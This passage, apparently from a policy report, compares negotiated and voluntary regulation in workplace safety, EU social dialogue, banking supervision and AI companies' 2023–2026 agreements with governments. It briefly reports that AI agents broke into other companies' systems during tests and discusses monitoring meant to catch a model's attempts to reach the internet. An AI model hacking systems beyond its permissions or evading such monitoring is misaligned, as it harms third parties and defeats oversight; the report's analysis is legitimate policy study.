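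Comparing similar countries removes some of these problems. *A comparison of inspection practices within the construction industry* reports that the death rate in Danish construction was 39% higher than in Swedish construction, although the two countries' laws differed only slightly. Both have strong unions and employers' federations. Danish inspectors used coercive tactics more, while Swedish inspectors more often encouraged firms to find their own solutions, which may have helped keep Sweden's death rate lower. The comparison at least shows that countries with similar laws and institutions can have quite different death rates.

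Studies within the United States have better controls. One compared firms that OSHA visited early in the year with firms it visited late, because only an early visit could do much to reduce that year's injuries. Boden reports that early visits were associated with 7% fewer injuries in 1973 and 2% fewer in 1974. A repeat of the study for 1976 to 1978 found no effect. Estimates collected by Chelius suggest that violations of the standards caused only about 10% to 30% of injuries, so even perfect enforcement would have had a limited effect.

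Chelius also cites a study of one state, which found that joint union–management safety committees reduced injuries more than government regulation did. Firms that already cared about safety may have been more likely to set up committees, but the finding still agrees with the evidence on the Swedish stewards.

Injury data are almost useless for judging rules on cancer-causing chemicals, because cancer may appear decades after exposure, when the worker has changed jobs and the agency has changed its rules. Researchers have to rely on exposure limits and air measurements instead.

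### Consensus in an adversarial system

In the 1980s American agencies began experimenting with negotiated rulemaking, which is closer to the Swedish method. An agency brings together representatives of the affected groups to draft a rule that all or most of them can accept. Congress endorsed the practice in 1990. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because the likely plaintiffs would have helped write them.

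Cary Coglianese tested both claims in 1997 on rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which used the method most. Caldart and Ashford (1998) summarise his results in *Negotiation as a Means of Developing and Implementing Occupational Health and Safety*. Negotiated rules took as long on average as similar rules the agency wrote in the ordinary way. Opponents challenged 50% of the negotiated rules in court, compared with 26% of all EPA rules and 35% of the more significant ones.

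Philip Harter, the lawyer whose 1982 article had done most to promote the method, replied in 2000 that Coglianese had measured the wrong things. Some of the delays came after the committees had finished. He argued that the lawsuits were mostly minor or concerned points on which a committee had not agreed. The sample was also small, with only twelve finished rules. If the true rate of lawsuits were 35%, six or more of twelve rules would be challenged in court by chance about one time in five. Coglianese's figures are therefore stronger evidence that negotiation had no large benefit than that it made lawsuits more likely.

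Neither measure shows whether the rules were strict. Caldart and Ashford examined strictness in four negotiations over toxic substances at work and concluded that ordinary rulemaking could have done as well or better.

The benzene talks were the clearest failure. In 1980 the Supreme Court had thrown out OSHA's limit of 1 ppm because the agency had not shown that exposure below the old limit of 10 ppm posed a significant risk. The old limit stayed in force. When talks began in 1983, the unions would not accept a limit above 1 ppm. Oil and chemical companies wanted 2 ppm, and the steel industry opposed any cut. The oil companies also worried that an official finding of risk would help people sue them.

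A union negotiator thought the benzene talks were making good progress until a lawyer for Vice President George Bush called both sides to say that the administration would approve no rule that either side was unhappy with. Without a new rule the limit stayed at 10 ppm, so this veto helped industry far more than labour, and industry became less interested in a deal. The Steelworkers' union and others then sued OSHA, which issued its new proposal just before the court was due to hear the case. The final rule of 1987 set the limit at 1 ppm, which was everything the unions had asked for.

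*Liberalism at Work*, a study of American workplace regulation, argues that Congress left workers' protection to the short-run balance of political forces, and the benzene case fits that description. The case also shows that a union's power to refuse depends on what happens afterward. The Steelworkers could hold out because they could go to court.

The formaldehyde negotiations took place under a more useful threat. OSHA had set a limit of 1 ppm in 1987, although it thought 0.5 ppm was feasible. Unions, industry and a public-interest group all sued, and in 1989 a court told the agency to tighten the limit or explain its decision better. The parties then negotiated among themselves and agreed on 0.75 ppm, halfway between the two figures, which OSHA adopted in 1992.

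Negotiators agreed more easily on MDA, an ingredient of some paints and coatings. The committee recommended a limit of 10 parts per billion, when average exposure was around 250. But OSHA estimated that only 400 workers were exposed and that compliance would cost an employer $5,450 a year. The EPA had also made clear that it would act if OSHA did not. The committee finished in 1987, and OSHA took another five years to issue the rule.

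These American committees copied corporatist bargaining but had no corporatist organisations behind them. Members could not commit everyone in their industry, the agency could rewrite the draft, and anyone could still sue. A Swedish confederation that broke a deal would face the same partner in later negotiations, but an American committee dissolved once it had reported.

### European agreements that became law, and some that did not

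The European Union gives unions and employers a stronger position. Before proposing a law on working conditions, the European Commission must consult their European federations, which can choose to negotiate an agreement themselves instead. The federations can then ask the Commission to propose the agreement to national ministers as a directive, a law that every member state must put into effect, or leave their national members to carry it out.

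Parental leave was the first success. The Commission had proposed a law in 1983, and Britain blocked it for a decade. A new treaty procedure allowed the other countries to go ahead without Britain, and in 1994 ministers used it to pass a law on works councils after talks between employers and unions had collapsed. This gave employers good reason to believe that refusing to negotiate would not prevent legislation. They reached an agreement with unions on parental leave in December 1995, and it became a directive in June 1996. It gave each parent at least three months off but did not require anyone to pay them.

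An agreement on part-time work followed the same route in 1997. It barred employers from treating part-timers worse than comparable full-time staff without an objective reason, and workers could rely on the resulting laws in court. Both directives were binding but not especially strict.

The 2002 agreement on telework made employers responsible for the health and safety of people working from home, and let worker representatives check conditions there with the teleworker's consent. But no directive followed, so the agreement's legal force varied by country. Poland and Hungary wrote rules on telework into their labour codes, while in Britain the agreement led only to guidance without legal force.

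Even a joint request for a directive does not guarantee one. In 2015 unions and employers in central government agreed that civil servants should have rights to information and consultation, and asked the Commission to propose these rights as law. The Commission declined in 2018. The European Public Service Union (EPSU) sued, and in September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission may decide whether to put such an agreement forward. A 2012 agreement on health and safety in hairdressing had already stalled because the Commission would not propose it as law.

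The judgment protects elected governments and the wider public from having to accept whatever two private organisations agree. It also weakens the unions' bargaining position. Employers negotiated over parental leave because they expected a law if they refused. If the Commission declines to legislate even when both sides ask it to, employers who would prefer no law are unlikely to fear that refusing to negotiate will lead to one.

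## What happened when banks negotiated their own supervision?

Unlike most of the workplace-safety talks, which included unions, government talks with banks over how much risk they may take usually involve only the banks and their regulator. Most of these deals are therefore state–industry bargains.

Banking resembles frontier AI in other ways. A few very large companies dominate it. Outsiders find a bank's risks hard to judge because the estimates depend on the bank's own mathematical models. Banks can move business abroad, or threaten to. The losses that matter most are rare and enormous. But banks are probably easier to supervise than AI developers. Regulators can learn from a long history of bank failures. They can also express much of a bank's safety as one audited figure, which they can't do for an AI developer. That figure is the bank's capital, roughly the shareholders' money that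 absorbs losses before anyone else has to pay.

### Five investment banks volunteer

Before 2004, no American regulator supervised the largest investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, oversaw their brokerage arms. But no law required the parent companies to meet capital or liquidity standards, as SEC chairman Christopher Cox later explained in a statement on the agency's website. In 2004 the SEC created a voluntary programme to fill the gap, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

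According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), each banking group agreed to hold capital worth at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets and enough liquid assets to get through a year without unsecured borrowing. It also agreed to report regularly and open its books to inspectors. In exchange, its brokerage arm could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed, which was the more favourable method. The banks also joined because a European law would have restricted their business in Europe unless an American regulator supervised the whole group.

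The European law worked as a legislative threat, but it mainly pushed the banks to have a supervisor and gave them little reason to want a demanding one. About 13 SEC staff monitored the banks, in teams of three, and another seven carried out inspections. The staff noticed that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, that it had borrowed heavily, and that some of its risk managers knew too little about mortgages, but they didn't make the bank correct these problems. The programme set no limit on leverage (borrowing relative to capital), and the SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them.

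In March 2008 Bear Stearns ran short of cash within days, and JP Morgan bought it with help from the central bank. The inspector general found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed. This counts against the programme more than a breach would have, because stricter enforcement of the same requirements would not have helped. The inspector general concluded that the programme failed in its mission, but did not claim that poor supervision caused the collapse.

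The programme's fault was adding no leverage limit of its own. The common criticism that it freed the banks from an old limit of 15 dollars of debt for each dollar of capital is mostly wrong. The old rule let brokers choose between that limit and a different test, and the economist Andrew Lo pointed out in 2012 that the large brokers had long used the other test.

Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and explained that the banks' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's authority over them. By then almost nothing of the programme remained. Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a takeover, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley had applied to become ordinary bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Those two accepted compulsory supervision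 when they badly needed the confidence and access to central bank loans that came with it.

### A benchmark run by a trade association

The SEC at least had inspectors, but Libor, the London Interbank Offered Rate, had none for most of its history. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, launched it in 1986. Every working day the association asked a panel of large banks what interest rate they would have to pay to borrow from other banks, discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the answers, and published the average of the rest. By 2012 at least $300 trillion of contracts depended on Libor, including many household mortgages.

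A single bank could still move the rate slightly, despite the averaging meant to prevent it, and a small movement could be worth a lot. Suppose sixteen banks submit rates evenly spaced from 3.01% to 3.16%, so that the middle eight average 3.085%. If the bank that should have submitted 3.12% submits 3.00% instead, the average falls to 3.075%. On $100 billion of contracts, that hundredth of a percentage point is worth $2.5 million over three months.

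Traders at several banks asked the colleagues who submitted their banks' Libor figures to adjust them slightly up or down. During the financial crisis, some banks also submitted low figures to hide how expensive their borrowing had become. Newspapers questioned the figures in the spring of 2008, and the head of the New York Federal Reserve sent the Bank of England suggestions for reform that June. The British Bankers' Association, which ran Libor, reviewed its procedures and made minor changes. It had no real power to investigate its members, who also had a financial interest in the rate.

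In June 2012 Barclays paid American and British authorities about $450 million, and other banks paid billions more over the next few years. The authorities imposed these penalties under general laws against false reporting and misconduct, and they were far heavier than anything in the association's own rules. Britain made submitting to Libor a regulated activity in 2013, with a criminal offence for manipulating it, and a commercial exchange company took over Libor from the association in 2014. But even honest banks had been estimating their submissions, because few still made the kind of loan Libor was supposed to measure. Regulators eventually phased it out, and the last panel of banks stopped submitting dollar rates in June 2023.

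### The Swiss bankers' code

The Swiss Bankers Association had more power over its members. In 1977 Credit Suisse revealed huge losses at its branch in Chiasso, on the Italian border, where managers had secretly invested money that Italian customers were hiding from their own government. That year the association and the Swiss National Bank produced a code of conduct. Banks that signed it promised to identify their customers and find out who owned the money behind shell companies. The code was a contract that nearly every bank signed, and a bank that broke it could owe a penalty of up to 10 million francs. On paper, the code was stronger than most of the environmental agreements.

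The code also had a large gap. A lawyer or other agent could sign a document called Form B and open an account without telling the bank the client's name. The Swiss banking commission abolished these accounts only in 1991, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The campaign group Public Eye argues in *Anti-money laundering* that banks continued to accept questionable customers and that the government acted only after three more scandals. The Money Laundering Act came into force in April 1998, 21 years after the code, according to the law firm Secretan Troyanov's *Recent Developments in the Prevention of Money Laundering in Switzerland* (1998).

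The code may have helped to delay that law. When voters rejected a proposal to loosen banking secrecy in 1984, the banks could point to the code as proof that they were already dealing with the problem. But hardly any country had a law against money laundering in 1977, and the United States did not make it a crime until 1986, so without the code there would probably have been no rule for the first few years.

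The statute did not replace the code. The Swiss Bankers Association's *Agreement on the Swiss banks' code of conduct* (2018) is still a contract between the association and the banks that sign it. The association's page *Combating money laundering* lists it alongside the criminal code, the 1998 act and the ordinance of the Swiss supervisor, FINMA. FINMA checks whether banks carry out their legal duties, and its ordinance refers them to the bankers' code for details on how to identify customers. This co-regulation combines the bankers' practical knowledge with duties that a bank can't escape by leaving the association.

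### Stricter capital, with a hole in it

The capital rules that Switzerland wrote after 2008 are better evidence for negotiation. In October 2008 the state had to rescue UBS, the country's largest bank. The government then appointed a commission of experts that included representatives of UBS, Credit Suisse, the central bank and the supervisor. In 2010 the commission recommended that the two banks hold total capital worth 19% of their risk-weighted assets, including 10% in ordinary shareholders' equity. The new international minimum was 10.5% in total, including 7% in equity. Parliament adopted the plan in 2011.

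The Swiss banks accepted stricter rules than the rest of the world required. The threat they faced was unusually strong, because each bank was larger than the Swiss economy and politicians on both the left and the nationalist right wanted to limit their size. The negotiators also left a lot to later rules and to the supervisor's discretion, especially the treatment of foreign subsidiaries.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026) explains that a Swiss parent bank can finance about half the value of its foreign subsidiaries with debt. Suppose a subsidiary is worth 100 on the books and the parent backs it with 50 of capital. If the subsidiary loses 60, the parent must cover the last 10 with capital that was protecting the rest of the bank. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, says this weakness contributed significantly to Credit Suisse's inability to recover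 without help in March 2023, when UBS took it over with state support. A parliamentary inquiry also criticised the supervisor in 2024 for granting Credit Suisse generous relief from its capital requirements years before. Because the bank could negotiate exceptions after the requirements were set, they were less strict in practice than the headline figure suggested.

In September 2025 the Swiss government opened a consultation on making banks back their foreign subsidiaries entirely with equity, phased in over seven years. UBS, by then the only bank the plan mattered to, fought it. Its chief executive was willing to accept a version that let the bank meet part of the requirement with special bonds, calling it "bearable" in Swissinfo's *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote* (2026).

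In September 2026 the upper house of the Swiss parliament rejected full capital backing for foreign subsidiaries by 23 votes to 22, then chose 90% by 29 to 16, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). On 24 November a lower-house committee also chose 90% over 80%, by 13 votes to 12, according to La Télé's *Lex UBS* (2026). The full lower house is due to vote in December.

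UBS and the government estimate the cost very differently. UBS says the 90% version would require an extra $16 billion of capital, which would leave it holding $33 billion more than before it took over Credit Suisse. The government put the requirement for full backing at about $20 billion, but calculated that UBS would have been only about $9 billion short if the rules had started in January 2026. Parliament can't easily check either side's assumptions.

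UBS can also threaten to leave. Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*, reports that the bank discussed moving its headquarters abroad, perhaps through a merger, and that the American investor Artisan Partners urged it to go. In the bargaining model, this threat gives the government more to lose from a strict law and so more reason to accept a weak one. The threat has had some effect at most, since both votes so far have ended closer to what the government wanted than to what the bank wanted.

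### Did corporatist countries do better in 2008?

In a 1996 book, William Coleman compared how five countries made financial policy, with Germany as the clearest corporatist example and the United States as the clearest pluralist one. Andreas Busch's *Banking Regulation and Globalization* (2009) followed the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland from the 1970s to the 1990s. It found that global markets had not made the four countries' systems alike, because national institutions continued to shape how each country responded. In Germany, for example, the private banks responded to a large bank failure in 1974 by building up their own deposit-insurance fund, which kept the state from imposing one.

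None of Busch's four countries escaped the crisis. The economists Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia classified countries by how badly their banks suffered from 2007 to 2011. Here are the ones that are easiest to place on the usual corporatism scales:

| | Systemic crisis | Borderline | No crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporatist | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Netherlands | Sweden, Switzerland | Finland, Norway |
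| Pluralist | Britain, United States | | Australia, Canada, New Zealand |

Corporatist countries did no better on this count. This is not very surprising, because unions rarely bargain over bank capital, and a bankers' association is the kind of narrow group Olson warned about. Its members keep the profits from risky lending in good years, while taxpayers bear much of the loss in bad ones.

The severe banking crises that Finland, Norway and Sweden went through in the early 1990s may explain more, since their banks and regulators were more careful afterwards. Canada's supervisor generally limited a bank's total assets to 20 times its capital, a simple leverage limit of the sort that the SEC's programme lacked.

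### What the American crisis produced

The United States responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which created a consumer-protection agency, brought much of the trade in derivatives under regulation and left agencies to write several hundred detailed rules. Consumer groups and unions had campaigned together for the act, and public anger about the bailouts gave them influence they would not have had in 2005. The timing fits what pluralist theory predicts.

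The part that drew the most attention, the Volcker Rule, bans banks from trading for their own profit. Congress had already softened it by letting banks keep trading on behalf of customers and hedge their risks, and a late compromise let them put up to 3% of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity. Five agencies then had to decide, for instance, where serving customers ends and speculation begins.

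Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, studied who tried to influence the agencies before they published a draft. She read about 8,000 comment letters and the agencies' meeting logs. Nearly all the letters came from the public, and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform* notes that more than 7,000 of them were form letters or variants. The letters that people wrote themselves averaged 86 words, according to The Faculty Lounge's *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011), and seldom suggested how to interpret anything. One read, "Being the crooks you are you will ignore this." The industry's letters were often long and full of data. The industry had an even larger advantage in meetings, more than three-quarters of which were with financial companies, their trade associations or their lawyers.

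These counts measure access, not influence. Agencies also had a legitimate reason to meet the banks, since only the banks knew how their trading desks worked. But the first draft, published in October 2011, was the kind of document one might expect an expert lobby to produce. It was 298 pages long, and Public Citizen (2011), a consumer group, complained that it drew too few bright lines between what banks could and could not do.

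The campaigners did better in the next round. The draft attracted over 17,000 comments, and Claypool and Naylor's *In record numbers, public citizens call for strong Volcker Rule* attributes more than 15,700 of them to Public Citizen's campaign. Some critics now had expertise as well. A coalition that included the main American union federation sent a 72-page letter, and The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule* describes a detailed submission from a group of Occupy Wall Street protesters, several of whom had worked in finance.

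In May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a multi-billion-dollar loss on trades it had described as hedging. The final Volcker Rule of December 2013 was stricter on hedging than the draft and required banks to tie each hedge to specific risks. Congress exempted most small banks in 2018, and regulators loosened other parts of the rule in 2019 and 2020. The ban on proprietary trading is still law, and a bank can't withdraw from it the way investment banks could have withdrawn from the SEC's programme.

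### Quiet politics

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, offers an explanation for why banks did so well in some of these cases and so badly in others. Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters were not paying attention. Their main tools were lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, who assumed managers understood the subject better. Campaign donations mattered less. When the public does care about an issue, as it often does about executive pay, politicians have a reason to defy business. Culpepper summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues.

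In Culpepper's account, public attention matters more than whether bargaining is corporatist or pluralist. He expects unions and employers to bargain over informal rules when attention is high, and business to govern itself when attention is low. In his chapter on the Netherlands, one of Europe's most corporatist countries, he rejects what he calls the "myth of the corporatist coalition". He argues that Dutch managers kept their takeover defences mainly through their own influence, without needing an alliance with labour.

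The banking cases fit this fairly well. The SEC's commissioners approved the investment banks' programme in 2004 after less than an hour's discussion, with almost no outside objection. Few people outside finance had heard of Libor before 2012. The Volcker Rule attracted wide public attention at first, but little during drafting until JPMorgan's loss put it back on the front pages.

The Swiss dispute shows the difference within a single package. The government could change some capital rules by ordinance, without a vote in parliament. After the consultation, it dropped or softened its plans for software, deferred tax assets and loss-absorbing bonds, which hardly any voters would recognise. It kept the demand for full capital backing of foreign subsidiaries, which the public associated with Credit Suisse. The government also had other reasons for its concessions, since its original plans went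 beyond international practice and the subsidiary requirement would provide some of the same protection.

One weakness of the theory is that the public usually starts to care about banking after a bank has failed. The failure also gives legislators new evidence and leaves the industry with less credibility and money, so effects attributed to public attention may come from the failure itself. Public attention also doesn't guarantee a well-designed rule. Members of the public who wrote letters about the Volcker Rule mostly demanded that it be strong and left the harder question of how to define a hedge to others.

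In Switzerland, opponents of a new law can force a national vote on it by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication. The Social Democrats have hinted that they may do this if parliament weakens the capital requirement, so a legislator who quietly helps UBS in committee may have to defend the result to voters nationwide.

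## What have AI companies' agreements with governments bound them to?

AI companies have made most of their safety promises in meetings with officials, where nobody else had a vote, whereas UBS has to argue over its capital in front of parliament and perhaps voters. Between July 2023 and September 2026, AI companies entered five main arrangements with governments, four in Washington and one at an international summit in Seoul. All five are voluntary state–industry bargains, and none lets a government fine a company for breaking its commitments. They differ more in how clearly they define what a company has agreed to do, which companies and models they cover, and who can check compliance.

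### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models deliberately to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them has the model. The remaining commitments were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people identify AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

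The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a model that only matched GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. In both versions, the companies intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

The commitments were loosely worded. Companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, for example, without saying what power a team should have. The White House also created no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises.

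Researchers later tried to do the monitoring themselves. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They then checked each of the 16 companies against the indicators, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

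The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places, each scoring more than 60%. IBM scored highest among the rest, at 53%.

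Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies published nothing that earned a point, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Companies scored best on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92%, but half of them made no models that produced either and scored well by default.

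These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. But the scoring was generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

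The study also can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem made the American chemical and climate programmes hard to judge. *MIT Technology Review* had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done in a year, and found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but less on sharing information and public reporting.

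### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were stricter. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, so the Seoul commitments covered more of the world's developers than any of the White House agreements.

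The clear deadline had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks when they signed, and Google had published one days earlier. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the ten days before the Paris summit, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. In March 2025, when twenty companies had signed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks. One of them, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was only a draft. xAI missed its own deadline for the final version and published it that August.

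After publishing the frameworks, companies were less reliable about following their spirit. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation for it about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul, but nobody had the authority to rule on the accusation.

A company also sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to relax them only after announcing the change publicly and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures had not kept up. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors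 carried on.

Both companies were describing the free-rider problem that peak associations exist to solve. A developer that stops at a threshold bears the whole loss, and its rivals take its customers. The Seoul commitments included no way to make all twenty companies stop together, so a company was most likely to break its promise to stop when keeping it became expensive. Neither revision clearly broke the commitments, because the signatories had promised to have a framework and follow it, but not that they would never weaken it.

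### Government testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department. The memoranda gave government scientists access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and widened the testing programme in May 2026.

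Of the five arrangements, this one provides the most convincing outside checking, because people who don't work for the company test the model directly. In July 2025 CAISI's researchers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. They could not have found these flaws by reading published documents alone. By combining the flaws, an attacker could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both within a day of receiving the report.

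But CAISI can't make a company submit a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. OpenAI had every reason to fix a flaw that let strangers impersonate its customers. It would be harder for the company to act voluntarily on a finding if that meant a six-month delay and several billion dollars in lost sales. The SEC had a similar weakness when it supervised Bear Stearns under a voluntary programme.

### The June order and an unpublished framework

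On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which AI companies can voluntarily let national security agencies examine their most cyber-capable models before release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The review window is 30 days, down from 90. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

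A shorter window matters less if the government can't stop a release when the window ends, but it still limits what the agencies can learn. In 30 days a team can run prepared tests of whether a model finds and exploits software flaws, but it has much less time to follow up a strange result or repeat the tests after the developer changes the model.

The detailed framework came later, and the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy that the rules were secret. Some of the secrecy is easy to defend, because a published list of test questions would help a developer train a model to pass them, and a description of what the agencies fear most could help an attacker.

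Those reasons apply to the tests but not to the basic terms. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken the framework unless they know which models it covers and what the company has agreed to do. Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the meeting. A small developer can't prepare for a review whose criteria it has never seen, while its largest competitors have discussed them with the government. The public can't rule out capture, even if the officials drafted the framework in good faith.

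### The accord of September 2026

Trump's next agreement with the industry was public, and followed reports from OpenAI and Anthropic that their AI agents had broken into other companies' computer systems. He signed it at the White House on 29 September 2026 with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and Seoul commitments, did not sign.

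Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text. Each company must take four steps:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intended) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and prevent models from hacking into other systems.
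2. Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work.
4. Give an independent committee of its board of directors the job of receiving reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and of making sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law, and that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it.

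Like the Seoul commitments, the accord covers unreleased models as well as released ones. Its first step applies during training, so it covers models that a company is still developing, including the kind that broke into other companies' systems during tests.

The accord demands much less of the controls themselves. The auditor has to find out whether they are "operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). If a company intends its monitoring to catch half of a model's attempts to reach the internet, and the monitoring does catch half, the company passes the audit. Bear Stearns was meeting its capital requirements when it collapsed, and an AI developer could likewise have controls that work exactly as intended but are too weak for the model they control.

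Trump called the accord "morally binding". Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who stood beside Trump, described the commitments as voluntary. Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other", but none of the four steps gives one company the right to inspect another.

Companies may still face some indirect legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised an independent audit and never hired an auditor might have deceived them. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced enforcement mechanism and noted that Trump omitted the commission when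 he listed agencies that could act against misuse of AI.

### What the companies and the president gained

The companies gave up fairly little by signing the self-policing accord. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), some of them were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, a more expensive step than anything the accord clearly requires.

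In return, the companies got public support from a president who promised the same day never to stifle the technology's growth. They also got his backing for new data centres, which many communities were resisting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

With the voluntary safety pact, Trump could show voters that he had done something about AI safety without passing a law he opposed. Five weeks before the midterm elections, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports the poll and Trump's assurance that the companies would make "massive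 contributions" to communities near their data centres.

The same article reports that AI executives and investors made some of the largest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee supporting Trump, in 2025. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The donations gave Trump a reason unrelated to safety to keep the industry content, though they do not prove that he asked for less than he would have otherwise. No union or safety group in the negotiations had the power to refuse a weak deal.

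In the bargaining model, a company concedes little when it doesn't expect a law, which was roughly the situation in September. Trump opposed federal legislation, and the vice president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete and that consensus was elusive. State legislators and some members of Congress wanted binding rules, but Trump and Johnson had given the industry little reason to expect a federal law soon.

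The model also supports a defence of the accord, because even a weak agreement may make the public safer than waiting for Congress would when a law is unlikely. Whether the accord does so depends on how much it adds to what companies were already doing, which nobody has measured.

The model's assumption that companies want to do as little as possible fits badly with Amodei's public statements. He had called for slower AI development and said at the White House that "the technology has very real risks", though he added that how to address them was still under discussion. A company that would accept a strict rule for everyone may still refuse to bind itself alone, and a voluntary accord with six signatures doesn't bind everyone.

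### From principles to dates

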